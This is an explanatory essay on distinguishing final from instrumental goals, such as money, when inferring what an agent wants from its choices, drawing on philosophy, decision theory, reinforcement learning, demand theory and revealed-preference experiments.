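# Telling final goals from instrumental goals such as money when inferring what an agent wants

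## Means, ends and observed choices

People want some things for their own sake and others because they lead to something else. Money is the most familiar example of the second kind, since most people would have little use for it in a place with nothing to buy. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have all asked how much one can infer from the pursuit of such a means about the goals behind it, often with only behavior as evidence.

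Suppose three people earn the same salary and each saves a third of it. Helen is saving for a house. Tomas plans to emigrate and needs enough to live on until he finds work abroad. Ruth likes having money and has no plans for it. An observer who can read their bank records but can't question them sees all three make the same transfer on the same day of every month. The records carry some information, since each person evidently prefers the savings to whatever the money would have bought right away. But what can the observer learn from this behavior about what each of them wants?

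### Final, instrumental and constitutive goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to another goal. An agent is anything that chooses, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. Philosophers often write "end" for "goal", and AI writers usually call a final goal a terminal goal.

In *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher Schmidtz uses a two-mile run to explain the difference between final and instrumental goals. If he wants to run simply to be out running, the run is a final goal. If he wants to run to be healthy, it is an instrumental goal. If he wants some aerobic exercise, the run is itself the exercise, rather than something that leads to exercise later. Schmidtz calls this a constitutive end, a goal whose achievement is a way of achieving, or a part of achieving, some further goal.

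The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a man whom a drunken reveller wakes at night, and who wants not to yell at him. His silence is a means if he keeps quiet so that nobody throws rocks at his window, but a constitutive goal if he does so because he wants to be civil and tolerant, since keeping quiet is an instance of civility. A passer-by could not tell which it is, because the man is silent either way. Money can also be a constitutive goal. For someone who wants not to depend on an employer, having a year's wages in the bank is a large part of being independent.

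One goal can be of several kinds at once. Schmidtz may run both because he enjoys it and because it keeps him healthy. The encyclopedia gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise. Helen may save because she wants a house and also because she enjoys watching the balance grow. So an observer may have to estimate how much each motive contributes to a person's saving, which is harder than identifying a single motive.

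Schmidtz also supplies the natural test for whether a goal is purely a means. If Kate wants to become a surgeon only for the prestige, she loses her reason to become one when she stops caring about prestige, but she would still have a reason if becoming a surgeon were a final goal for her. The test concerns her reasons for wanting it now, so how she came to want it can be misleading. Schmidtz separates the reasons for adopting a goal from the reasons for pursuing it afterwards. He may have cultivated a love of writing partly because it would help him get a university post, but he finds it implausible that he must therefore stop wanting to write when he retires. Similarly, some people seem to save money for a purpose at first and later for the sake of having it.

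### Why a means can lose its point

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, describes a person who wants chocolate and pockets their car keys to drive to the supermarket for it. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, so the person takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza by telephone. After the news, the person still wants chocolate but no longer wants the keys, although nothing has happened to the keys.

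Instrumental value, then, depends on the consequences that the agent expects. The person would have put the keys away even if the radio report had been false. Yudkowsky gives a second case, in which someone wants to give penicillin to a sister who has pneumonia. If that person came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would want to withhold it, but they would still want their sister to live just as much. Two people with the same final goals can therefore pursue opposite means because they believe different things, while people with different final goals can pursue the same means, as the three savers do.

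People don't work out the consequences of an action afresh each time. Someone who knows that getting into the car is usually useful can plan on that basis without going through the whole chain of consequences. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as a shortcut that people drop wherever the usual link fails. For example, nobody who wanted to drive to the shop would get into the car by tearing its door off with a steam shovel. He thinks people rarely lose track of plans they have made themselves, which is plausible for car keys but less obviously so for money. People hold money for decades, often with no particular purchase in mind, so no single piece of news could make it pointless to hold.

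Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* points out that the instrumental values of a chain of events do not add up to a meaningful total, because the sum may count the same good more than once. If keys, a car and a journey matter only because they lead to chocolate, they are not three more goods to add to the chocolate. Similarly, the fact that Helen wants her salary, her savings and her house does not mean she has three final goals.

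### Preference, utility and expected utility

An agent has a preference when it ranks one option over another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks will depend on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. A preference between goods can thus depend on both final goals and beliefs about what the goods will do.

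In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice and leaving mental states out altogether. Most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices. On Samuelson's definition, Helen, Tomas and Ruth have so far shown the same preference, and there is nothing further to find behind it. Asking how their goals differ makes sense only if preferences are judgements that explain choices.

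Utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The standard way to measure it uses lotteries, and *Decision Theory* illustrates this with three holidays. An agent likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, so we set the utility of Cardiff at 1 and that of Amsterdam at 0. We then offer the agent a choice between a trip to Bangkok and a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until the agent likes both options equally. If that happens when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

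The scale is arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4 without changing any choice. The scale also can't be used to compare people. One traveller may love Cardiff while another merely dislikes it less than the other two cities, yet their choices among the three cities and all the lotteries over them could be identical. Similarly, Ruth and Helen might make the same choices about saving without caring about it equally.

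The lottery method relies on the idea of expected utility, which extends to any action with uncertain results. Multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given the action, then add up the products:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

In Yudkowsky's penicillin case, the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she does not, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has 0.3. An agent who maximizes expected utility therefore gives her the drug. The utilities apply to outcomes and the expected utilities to actions, and only the utilities describe what the agent finally wants.

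### Bayes' rule

An observer has to run this reasoning backwards, from the action to the goal. Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for doing so:

P(goal | conduct) = P(conduct | goal) × P(goal) / P(conduct)

The observer starts with a probability for each possible goal, multiplies it by how likely the observed behavior would be if the agent had that goal, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the observer initially gives a probability of 1/3 to each of three explanations for Tomas's saving: he wants a house, he wants to emigrate, or he likes money. Suppose too that someone with any of these goals would save a third of their salary with probability 0.8. Then the bank records don't change the probabilities, and ten more years of the same records wouldn't either. Now suppose Tomas enrols in an evening class in Portuguese, which a would-be emigrant does with probability 0.5 and someone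 with either of the other goals does with probability 0.05. The probability that he wants to emigrate rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05 + 0.05), or about 0.83, and the other two fall to about 0.08 each.

These figures are invented for convenience, but choosing them is difficult in practice. Bayes' rule does not supply the 0.5 and the 0.05, so the observer has to estimate them from assumptions about how people with each goal behave and what they believe. For example, someone who wants to move to Lisbon but is convinced that everyone there speaks English may never enrol.

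### Reward and value

In the penicillin calculation, an action leads directly to an outcome. Yudkowsky notes that instrumental values disappear entirely from such a model. Money would disappear too, because its value lies in helping an agent get from one event to the next. A model needs intermediate steps to represent it.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from the results of one's actions, has such a model. In the version set out in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent is in some state at each moment, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The reward function specifies how much each state or step matters to the agent in itself. The value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards. A state can have a low reward and a high value if states with high rewards regularly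 follow it.

Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The discount factor γ, which Sutton and Barto call the "discount rate", is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. A reward one step later is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps later by γ², and so on. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward, and as γ approaches 1 the agent gives later rewards more weight.

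Reward and value can differ with only two steps. Suppose saving gives Helen a reward of −1 now, because she goes without things, and a house worth 10 at the next step. Saving gives Ruth a reward of 8 now, from having the money, and nothing later. Either could instead spend the money for a reward of 2 now and nothing later. With γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

| Choice | Reward now | Reward at the next step | Value |
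|---|---|---|---|
| Helen saves | −1 | 10 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
| Ruth saves | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Either spends | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both women value saving at 8 and spending at 2, so both save. But saving gives Helen less immediate reward than spending would. If γ were 0, she would spend the money and Ruth would still save. Helen saves only when γ is above 0.3, the point at which −1 + 10γ equals 2.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use these two functions to state the old distinction formally, with reward expressing final goals and value expressing instrumental goals. As Sutton and Barto put it, rewards are primary and values secondary, because without rewards there could be no values, but agents choose by value. Choices are therefore primarily evidence about value, and an observer who wants to know someone's final goals has to infer reward from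 value.

This translation works less well for constitutive goals. When Schmidtz runs in order to get exercise, he gets the exercise during the run rather than at a later step, so its reward looks the same as the reward of running for its own sake. An observer can distinguish the two only when Schmidtz has another way to get exercise, such as the stationary bicycle he also considers.

All this rests on a larger assumption, that a single number per step can capture what an agent wants. Sutton and Barto call this the reward hypothesis. They say it has proved widely useful for thinking about goals, but allow that their framework may not represent every problem of learning to decide. The assumption is probably good enough for savers and houses.

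### What success would mean

An observer might want to know a person's goals in order to predict what she will do. While circumstances stay the same, the observer hardly needs to know them, since the prediction that each of the three savers will save a third again next month has been right every time. Goals begin to matter when circumstances change. If a relative left each saver a house, Helen would probably stop saving so hard. Ruth and Tomas might well sell theirs and bank the proceeds, and Tomas would then leave by the spring.

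An observer might want to know an agent's goals in order to help. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Here the assistant needs to know about an option Alice didn't have when she chose, and the record of her choices may contain nothing like it.

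Predicting what a person will do and helping her often require the same knowledge, but not when she is mistaken about how to achieve her goal. If a woman believes that penicillin causes pneumonia, an observer should predict that she will keep it from her sick sister. To help her, the observer has to know that she wants her sister to live, and tell her that she is wrong about the drug.

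## How other goals create a want for money

The woman in the penicillin case wants the drug for one thing it will do. Money has many uses, so how much a person wants it depends on the best use she can find for it. Economists make this precise by working out what someone would buy with a given income and taking the utility of those purchases as the utility of the income.

### Indirect utility

Take a person who gets utility u(x) from a bundle of goods x. The goods have prices p, and she has an income m to spend on them. She buys whichever affordable bundle has the highest utility, which economists write as x*(p, m). The indirect utility function gives the utility she ends up with:

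v(p, m) = u(x*(p, m))

*Demand Theory 2* (Border 2020) lists several properties of this function, one of which amounts to a test of whether money is purely a means. If all prices and her income double together, v stays the same, because she can afford the same bundles as before. Someone who enjoyed the size of her bank balance for its own sake would be better off after the doubling, so an economist would have to put wealth directly into u, alongside the goods, to describe her.

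The marginal utility of money, ∂v/∂m, is the extra utility from one more unit of income. Economists often write it as λ. *Classical Demand Theory* derives it from the conditions for a buyer's best purchase, where the marginal utility of each good she buys equals λ times its price. If a dollar spent on bread added more utility than a dollar spent on cheese, she would move money from cheese to bread until the two were equal. One more dollar of income then adds the same utility whichever good she spends it on. If she has bought everything she wants and still has money left, λ is zero.

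Prices affect v as well. Suppose she buys 80 books a month and the price of a book goes up by a cent. Her usual purchases now cost 80 cents more, so the rise hurts her about as much as losing 80 cents would. She could buy fewer books, but for such a small rise this would hardly help, because she was already spending her money as well as she could. The harm done by a small price rise is therefore λ times the quantity she buys. Rearranging gives Roy's identity, which takes its name from the French economist René Roy:

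quantity of good i = −(∂v/∂pᵢ) / (∂v/∂m)

Multiplying all utilities by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by ten, so the arbitrary scale of utility doesn't affect the answer. But an observer needs to know how v changes with prices as well as income.

### Opposite tastes, the same want for money

Ines and Karl each have 1,000 dollars a month, which they spend on books at 10 dollars each and wine at 20 dollars a bottle. With x for the number of books and y for the number of bottles, both have the utility function

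u = a ln x + (1 − a) ln y

where ln is the natural logarithm and a, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the person cares about books. For Ines a is 0.8, and for Karl it is 0.2.

The marginal utility of a book is a/x and that of a bottle is (1 − a)/y. Each equals λ times the price, so if p is the price of a book and q that of a bottle,

px = a/λ and qy = (1 − a)/λ

The left-hand sides add up to income m and the right-hand sides to 1/λ. So λ = 1/m, and a has dropped out. Putting this back gives x = am/p and y = (1 − a)m/q, which means that Ines buys 80 books and 10 bottles while Karl buys 20 books and 40 bottles. Their indirect utility is

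v = ln m − a ln p − (1 − a) ln q + k

where k depends only on a.

The marginal utility of money is thus 1/1,000 for both of them. Different people's utilities have no common scale, so this match alone would prove little. But their utility functions also share the term ln m, so while prices stay fixed they will make the same choices between incomes, including risky ones. The eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined a pauper with a lottery ticket that would pay either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal probability, and asked whether he would be foolish to sell it for 9,000. The statistician Savage (1972) retells the story in *Foundations of Statistics*. If the pauper owns 100 ducats and has the utility function above, keeping the ticket is as good for him as having about 1,418 ducats in total for certain, so he should sell it for anything over 1,318. This holds whether he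 would spend the money mostly on books or mostly on wine.

An observer can still find a from what Ines and Karl buy, because Ines spends 80 percent of her income on books and Karl spends 20 percent, whatever the prices. If the price of books doubles, v falls by a ln 2, which is about 0.55 for Ines and 0.14 for Karl. Border (2020), in *Topics in Demand Theory*, describes how to express such losses in money by finding the income that would give someone the same utility at different prices. With books at 20 dollars, Ines would need 1,741 dollars a month to be as well off as before, and Karl would need 1,149. So if a firm in a town with those prices offered each of them an otherwise identical job at 1,500 dollars a month, Karl would take it and Ines would not.

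A shopper's purchases don't show how quickly her want for money declines as she gets richer. *Classical Demand Theory* also uses the formula u = xᵃy¹⁻ᵃ, which ranks all bundles of books and wine exactly as the logarithmic formula does. A shopper with this utility function and an a of 0.8 would buy what Ines buys. But this shopper's v is proportional to her income, so the tenth thousand dollars is worth as much to her as the first, and in the pauper's place she would refuse anything less than 10,000 ducats. To tell her from Ines, an observer needs to see other choices, such as those between gambles.

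Few formulas hide tastes as completely as the logarithmic one. Suppose each thousand dollars up to 90 thousand adds 1 to Helen's utility, and each thousand beyond that adds 3, because it goes towards a better house. She would then prefer an even gamble between 80 and 100 thousand, with an expected utility of 100, to a sure 90 thousand, with a utility of 90. *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries* (Machina, 2000) notes that planning to buy a large indivisible good can produce such a kink, or sudden change of slope, in the utility of money. Tax brackets and the option of bankruptcy can produce kinks too, so an observer who noticed one in Helen's choices would want to check for these other causes before concluding that she was saving for a house.

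### Outcomes that are themselves gambles

So far Ines and Karl have known exactly what their money would buy, but people seldom do. The effect of a million dollars on someone's life depends on future prices, her health and much else that she can't foresee, so having the money isn't itself an outcome.

Savage, whose axioms for rational choice lead to expected utility, makes this point with a man called Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. How much Jones would enjoy each option depends on what happens later. The convertible is more fragile, which is worth putting up with only if he gets the long vacation in the sun that he hopes for. He would keep the money if he thought illness in the family was about to cause a financial emergency, and would gladly spend it on a car if he feared inflation.

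Savage therefore imagines a "grand world", in which a person makes one decision about how to live and its consequences are final. The limited problems people actually think about are small worlds. A consequence in a small world, such as winning a thousand dollars, is an act in the grand world, with uncertain results of its own. Its small-world utility is its expected utility in the grand world. Savage grants that a cash prize is, more exactly, an opportunity to choose among many purchases, but suggests representing it by the best of them. This step turns the utility of goods into the indirect utility of income.

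Savage finds that utilities carry over from the grand world to the small one, but that probabilities may not. Suppose Jones thinks high and low inflation are equally likely, and that a thousand dollars would add 1 to his utility if inflation is low but only 0.5 if it is high. A ticket that pays a thousand dollars if inflation is low then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while a ticket that pays the same amount if inflation is high has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An observer who assumes that the prize is worth the same to Jones in both cases will conclude that he thinks low inflation is twice as likely as high inflation.

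Savage thought there was little danger of being misled in this way, but he admitted having no practical test for it and saw that as a reason for caution. He was more confident about lotteries, because the number on a ticket drawn from a drum normally affects nobody's life except through the prize. Choices about such lotteries are therefore better evidence of how much someone wants money than bets on the economy are. According to *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017), Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside small worlds, but modern Bayesians act as if applying it were rational everywhere.

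### Making plans before the money comes

People often have to make plans before they know how much money they will have. Machina notes that this is true in farming, insurance and investment.

Suppose Omar has to sign a lease today and will learn next month whether his income for the year is 0, 50 or 100 thousand dollars. Plan A, renting a flat in town, would give him a utility of 0, 2 or 4 at those incomes. Plan B, renting a room from his cousin, would give him 1, 1.9 or 2. The table gives the expected utility of each plan for four income prospects. The last two columns give the utility of each prospect if he has to sign now and if he can wait until he knows his income.

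| Income prospect | Plan A | Plan B | Signs now | Signs later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for certain | 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Even gamble on 0 or 100 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Half chance of 50, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.5 |
| Quarter chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

If Omar has to sign now, he is indifferent between a sure 50 and an even gamble on 0 or 100. Mixing each half and half with an income of 0 produces the prospects in the last two rows, and of these he prefers the half chance of 50. This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires someone who is indifferent between two prospects to remain indifferent when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third.

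Yet Omar's final goals are orderly. He has a definite utility for each home at each income, and he maximizes expected utility. He breaks the axiom because the larger risk of having no income makes him choose the room, and once there, an income of 100 is hardly better for him than one of 50. No utility function over income alone can reproduce his choices, since any function that gave the first two prospects equal expected utilities would also give the other two equal expected utilities.

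If the landlord let him wait until he knew his income, Omar could choose the room at an income of 0 and the flat otherwise. Incomes of 0, 50 and 100 would then have utilities of 1, 2 and 4, and he would satisfy the axiom. He would also prefer the even gamble to a sure 50. An observer who knew nothing about the lease might think he had started to like risk.

Economists call preferences over incomes, such as Omar's, "induced preferences" because they result from a person's preferences over consumption and the decisions he must make along the way. Mossin (1969), in *A Note on Uncertainty and Preferences in a Temporal Context*, and Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, were among the first to argue that such preferences can depend on when a person learns his income, and need not fit expected utility even if his preferences over consumption do. Kreps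 and Porteus (1979) later took up the subject in *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and Induced Preferences*, as did Machina (1984) in *Temporal Risk and the Nature of Induced Preferences*.

Omar also dislikes mixtures as such. An even chance of getting 50 is worth 1.45 to him if he has to sign now, but it would be worth 1.5 if he could find out before signing whether he would get it. Sarver (2021) describes a similar pattern in someone who is up for promotion. She doesn't know exactly what the new job would be like, so she faces a gamble even if she is certain to get it. If she dislikes mixtures, she will still pay a premium to be certain of the promotion.

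Omar wants early news about his income because it would help him choose a home. An example in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes Towards the Timing of the Resolution* (Chew and Epstein, 1989) suggests that people may also want early news for its own sake. A doctoral student about to leave for a prepaid month in France can learn her exam results either before she goes or when she gets back. The trip will go ahead either way, but some students would want to know at once and others would rather wait. News about money can help people plan, so to study this second kind of preference, Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) used lotteries over time spent working on a task and time spent watching YouTube, rather than over money. By the time subjects in their experiment knew what they would consume, they could no longer change it.

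Hidden decisions may also mislead an observer about what someone believes. Kelsey and Milne (1999), in *Induced Preferences, Nonadditive Beliefs, and Multiple Priors*, consider a person who follows Savage's axioms but can secretly influence how likely the outcomes are. Suppose a saleswoman will meet her target with probability 0.7 if she works hard and 0.3 if she doesn't, and doesn't mind which she does. If she values gambles at their average payout, she will pay up to $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if she meets the target, and the same for one that pays $100 if she misses it. An observer who infers her beliefs from these prices will conclude that she gives each event a probability of 0.7, although only one of them can happen.

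Nobody could exploit these prices by selling her both tickets for 140 dollars and paying out only 100. Once she had one ticket, the other would be worth only 30 dollars to her, because the pair pays 100 for certain. Milne and Kelsey, in *Induced Preferences and Decision-Making Under Risk and Uncertainty*, show more generally that preferences of this kind do not leave a person open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

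### Paying people to want something

Experimental economists use the fact that money can pass its value on to other things. By offering money for a worthless token, they can make people want the token to a degree known in advance. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, calls the reasoning behind this method "induced value theory".

In a typical laboratory market, a buyer can hand in q units of an imaginary commodity and receive R(q) dollars from the experimenter. Suppose she gets 10 dollars for the first unit, 7 for the second and 4 for the third. If the market price p is 6 dollars, she should buy two units, because she makes 4 dollars on the first and 1 on the second but would lose 2 on a third. The experimenter can work this out without knowing what she will do with her winnings. If U is her utility of money, she chooses q to maximize U(R(q) − pq), and as long as U always increases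 with money, the same q maximizes R(q) − pq, so Ines and Karl would buy the same number of units.

Smith points out that paper money, shares and bonds get their value in the same way, from the rights that come with holding them. Without the right to exchange the commodity for cash, a subject would have no more reason to buy it than an investor would have to buy Chrysler stock that gave no claim on the company's earnings or assets.

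The method works only under several conditions, which Smith set out more fully in 1982. Subjects must always prefer more money to less. Their payments must depend on what they do in a way they understand, so a flat fee for turning up doesn't count. The payments must be large enough to outweigh boredom and the effort of thinking. And subjects must care only about their own earnings, which is why experimenters often keep each person's payments private.

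When the payments are uncertain, the shape of U matters again, since a cautious subject may turn down a gamble that a bolder one accepts. Some experimenters avoid this problem by paying in tokens that raise the subject's chance of winning a single cash prize. Suppose one token gives her a 25 percent chance of the prize and two tokens make it certain. An even gamble between no tokens and two then gives her a 50 percent chance, so she should prefer it to one token for certain, however cautious she is with money. Even Omar should prefer the gamble, because a better chance of the prize is good for him in either home.

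In practice an experimenter can't be sure that all the conditions hold. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, says that every experiment tests a theory together with auxiliary hypotheses, including that the payments are adequate, the instructions are clear and the subjects are suitable. If a buyer passes up a unit on which she would have made a dollar, the theory may be wrong about how people choose, or she may have misread the instructions or thought a dollar too little to bother with.

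## What spending and earning reveal

In Smith's laboratory market, the experimenter knows what each unit is worth to a buyer and works out from that what the buyer should pay. An observer of ordinary shoppers must reason in reverse, from what people pay to what they want. Money makes this easier because people can exchange it for almost anything. A farmer who swaps eggs for cloth shows only that she would rather have the cloth than the eggs. If she buys the cloth for 40 dollars, she shows that she would rather have it than anything else she knew she could get for that money.

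### Consistent and inconsistent shoppers

Samuelson's proposal to define preference by choice led to a test of whether someone's purchases are consistent. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, economists call the first bundle "revealed preferred" to the second. She fails the test if, on another day, she buys the second bundle when she could have afforded the first.

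Suppose Nadia and Paul each spend 10 dollars a week on lunches. In the first week a sandwich costs 2 dollars and a coffee costs 1 dollar, and in the second week the prices are swapped. They buy the same lunches as each other in the first week but different ones in the second.

| Lunches | Cost at first week's prices | Cost at second week's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Both, first week: 4 sandwiches, 2 coffees | 10 | 8 |
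| Nadia, second week: 8 sandwiches, 1 coffee | 17 | 10 |
| Paul, second week: 2 sandwiches, 4 coffees | 8 | 10 |

Nadia's choices are consistent. In the second week she could have bought the first week's lunches again and had 2 dollars left, so she evidently prefers the new lunches, which she couldn't afford in the first week. Paul bought 4 sandwiches and 2 coffees in the first week, although he could have afforded 2 sandwiches and 4 coffees plus an extra sandwich. In the second week he bought 2 sandwiches and 4 coffees, although he could have afforded 4 sandwiches and 2 coffees plus an extra coffee. If he always prefers more food and drink to less, no single ranking of lunches explains both choices. But the test assumes that tastes stay the same while prices change, and Paul's may have changed, for example because he slept badly in the second week.

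A longer chain of purchases can also be inconsistent, with the first bundle revealed preferred to the second, the second to the third, and so on back to the first. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any such cycle in which at least one rejected bundle was strictly cheaper than the one bought instead.

### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximizes a utility function that increases with the amount of each good will satisfy GARP, since a cycle would require some bundle to have more utility than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that some increasing utility function explains any finite record of purchases that satisfies GARP. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) describes GARP as the only consequence of utility maximization for such data. Some assumption that people want more is essential,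 because a person indifferent between all bundles could make any purchases.

The theorem also provides a way to construct a utility function. Write xₜ for the bundle someone buys at prices pₜ, and pₜ · x for the cost of a bundle x at those prices. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there are numbers uₜ, and positive numbers λₜ, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

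According to *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019), the economist Hal Varian showed that u can be read as the shopper's utility and λ as her marginal utility of income at each purchase.

For Nadia, we can set u₁ to 0 and both λs to 1. In the first week, her second week's lunches would have cost 7 dollars more than she spent, so u₂ can be at most 7. In the second week, her first week's lunches would have cost 2 dollars less than she spent, so u₂ must be at least 2. Any value from 2 to 7 works. For Paul, both differences are −2, so each u would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible.

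The numbers then give a utility for every bundle, including those Nadia never bought:

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ)

Her first week's lunches have a utility of 0 whether u₂ is 2 or 7. But six sandwiches and no coffee have a utility of −2 if u₂ is 2, and of 2 if u₂ is 7. Both functions fit everything she bought, but she would have given up her two coffees for two more sandwiches only if u₂ is 7. Similarly, if λ₁ is 1, λ₂ could be 0.1 or 3, so we can't even tell from her purchases in which week a dollar was worth more to her.

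Further purchases at other prices would rule out some of these functions, but would never leave only one. Any increasing transformation of a function that fits, such as doubling it, also fits, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out. These functions also rank only sandwiches and coffees, so they would be the same whether Nadia drinks coffee for the taste or to stay awake in the afternoon.

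### Willingness to pay

A person's willingness to pay for something is the most she would give for it. Suppose a concert would add b to someone's utility and the ticket costs only a small part of her income. Paying a price p then costs her about λp in utility, where λ is again her marginal utility of money. She gains from going as long as b is greater than λp, so the most she would pay is

willingness to pay = b / λ

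For a small amount of an ordinary good, b is the marginal utility of the good, and willingness to pay is b divided by the marginal utility of money. Her willingness to pay can be high because she wants the good very much or because she has little other use for the money.

Suppose Vera and Leo each pay 50 dollars for a concert ticket, and the marginal utility of a dollar is 0.02 for Vera and 0.002 for Leo. Then the concert is worth at least 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit of utility to Vera and at least 0.1 to Leo. These are lower bounds because either might have paid more.

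Different people's utilities have no common scale, so these figures don't show that Vera wants to hear the concert ten times as much as Leo does. Multiplying all of Leo's utilities by ten would raise his figure to 1 without changing any of his choices. An observer who wants to compare the two has to add an assumption. A common one is that people get much the same utility from the same income, so that a dollar matters less to the richer of the two, as it does under the logarithmic formula. This assumption may be reasonable on average, but it could easily be wrong about Vera and Leo.

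Comparing one person's wants with each other is easier. If Vera would pay up to 50 dollars for the concert and 25 for a play, the concert adds about twice as much to her utility, whatever her λ is.

### Giving up pay for better hours

People also reveal what they want by the pay they turn down, but ordinary wage records are poor evidence of this. In survey data from the United States, workers with a formal arrangement to work from home earned about 10 percent more than similar workers without one. The more likely explanation is that workers who can get high pay can also get pleasant conditions, not that employers have to pay people extra to work from home.

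Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, avoided this problem by varying pay themselves. They recruited call center staff in 68 US metropolitan areas and had about 7,000 applicants choose between two job descriptions while applying. One was usually a standard job, with 40 hours a week in an office from nine to five. The other differed in its hours or place of work. Either job could pay more, by a random amount of up to 5 dollars an hour, and the average wage on offer was about 17 dollars an hour. Mas and Pallais used the share of applicants who chose each job at each wage gap to estimate how much pay people would give up for the arrangement they preferred.

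| Arrangement, compared with the standard job | Average pay given up, dollars an hour | A quarter would give up at least |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one's own schedule | 0.48 | 1.79 |
| Choosing how many hours to work, up to 40 | −0.22 | 1.14 |
| Option of working from home | 1.33 | 2.45 |
| Avoiding a schedule the employer sets a week ahead | 3.41 | 5.20 |

On average, applicants would give up about 8 percent of their wages for the option to work from home and 20 percent to avoid a schedule set by the employer. Preferences vary widely, though. About 60 percent of applicants put no value on choosing their own schedule, while a quarter would give up at least a tenth of their pay for it.

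Some applicants weren't reading carefully. When one of two otherwise identical jobs was marked unavailable, 13 percent chose it anyway. If inattentive people choose at random, about a quarter of applicants were inattentive, and Mas and Pallais corrected their estimates for this. Another weakness is that nobody told applicants these were the actual openings, and their choice didn't affect whether they got a job. In a separate national survey, people would give up 10 percent of their pay to work from home, close to the figure for applicants, but 29 percent to avoid a schedule set by the employer.

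Applicants could have disliked employer-set schedules because they are unpredictable or because they can include evenings and weekends. To find out which, Mas and Pallais offered other applicants a job that could also include evenings and weekends but had the same hours every week. These applicants required just as much extra pay as for the unpredictable schedule. Others required 14 percent more for a regular shift that ran into the evening and 19 percent more for one that included weekends. So applicants mostly disliked the evening and weekend hours themselves. The first choice alone couldn't have shown this, and even the later ones don't show whether people want their weekends for their children, for church or for sleep.

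Applicants also chose between working 20 and 40 hours a week. The typical applicant would accept 10 dollars an hour for 40 hours rather than 16 dollars an hour for 20, which means working 20 more hours for 80 more dollars, or 4 dollars an hour. Between 40 and 50 hours, the average value of an hour rose to about 20 dollars. Such a figure is again a ratio of the value of time to the value of money. Most applicants in the main experiment were out of work, so the low value they put on their time may reflect an urgent need for money rather than a lack of other things to do.

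### The price of being generous

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether people's choices to give money away also satisfy the axiom. In the experiment, 176 economics students each made eight or eleven decisions about how to divide tokens between themselves and another, anonymous student. A token could be worth more to one person than to the other, so giving the other student a dollar cost between 25 cents and 4 dollars. The experimenters then paid out one of each student's decisions in real money.

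Suppose a student divides 60 tokens between herself and another student, and each token is worth one point if she keeps it and two points to the other student if she passes it. A student who cares only about her own earnings keeps them all. One who wants equal earnings passes 20, which gives both students 40 points. One who wants the largest total passes all 60. Making tokens worth more to the recipient helps distinguish the wish for equal earnings from the wish for the largest total. If each token were worth the same to both students, every division would give the same total, so a student who cared only about the total might also split the tokens equally.

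Twenty-three percent of the students never gave anything, 14 percent always equalized earnings, and 6 percent gave each token to whoever would get more from it. The others fell somewhere in between, but nearly all the students were consistent. Only 18 of the 176 violated any of the axioms that Andreoni and Miller tested, and most of those violations would disappear with a tiny change to one choice. Their index of how serious a violation is measures how far one would have to shrink a person's budgets to remove it. Paul's lunches would score 0.8, because each week he turned down a bundle that cost 8 of his 10 dollars. Only three students scored below 0.95. The test was not too easy, since 78 percent of simulated students who chose at random over the eight budgets violated the axioms, and 95 percent did over the eleven.

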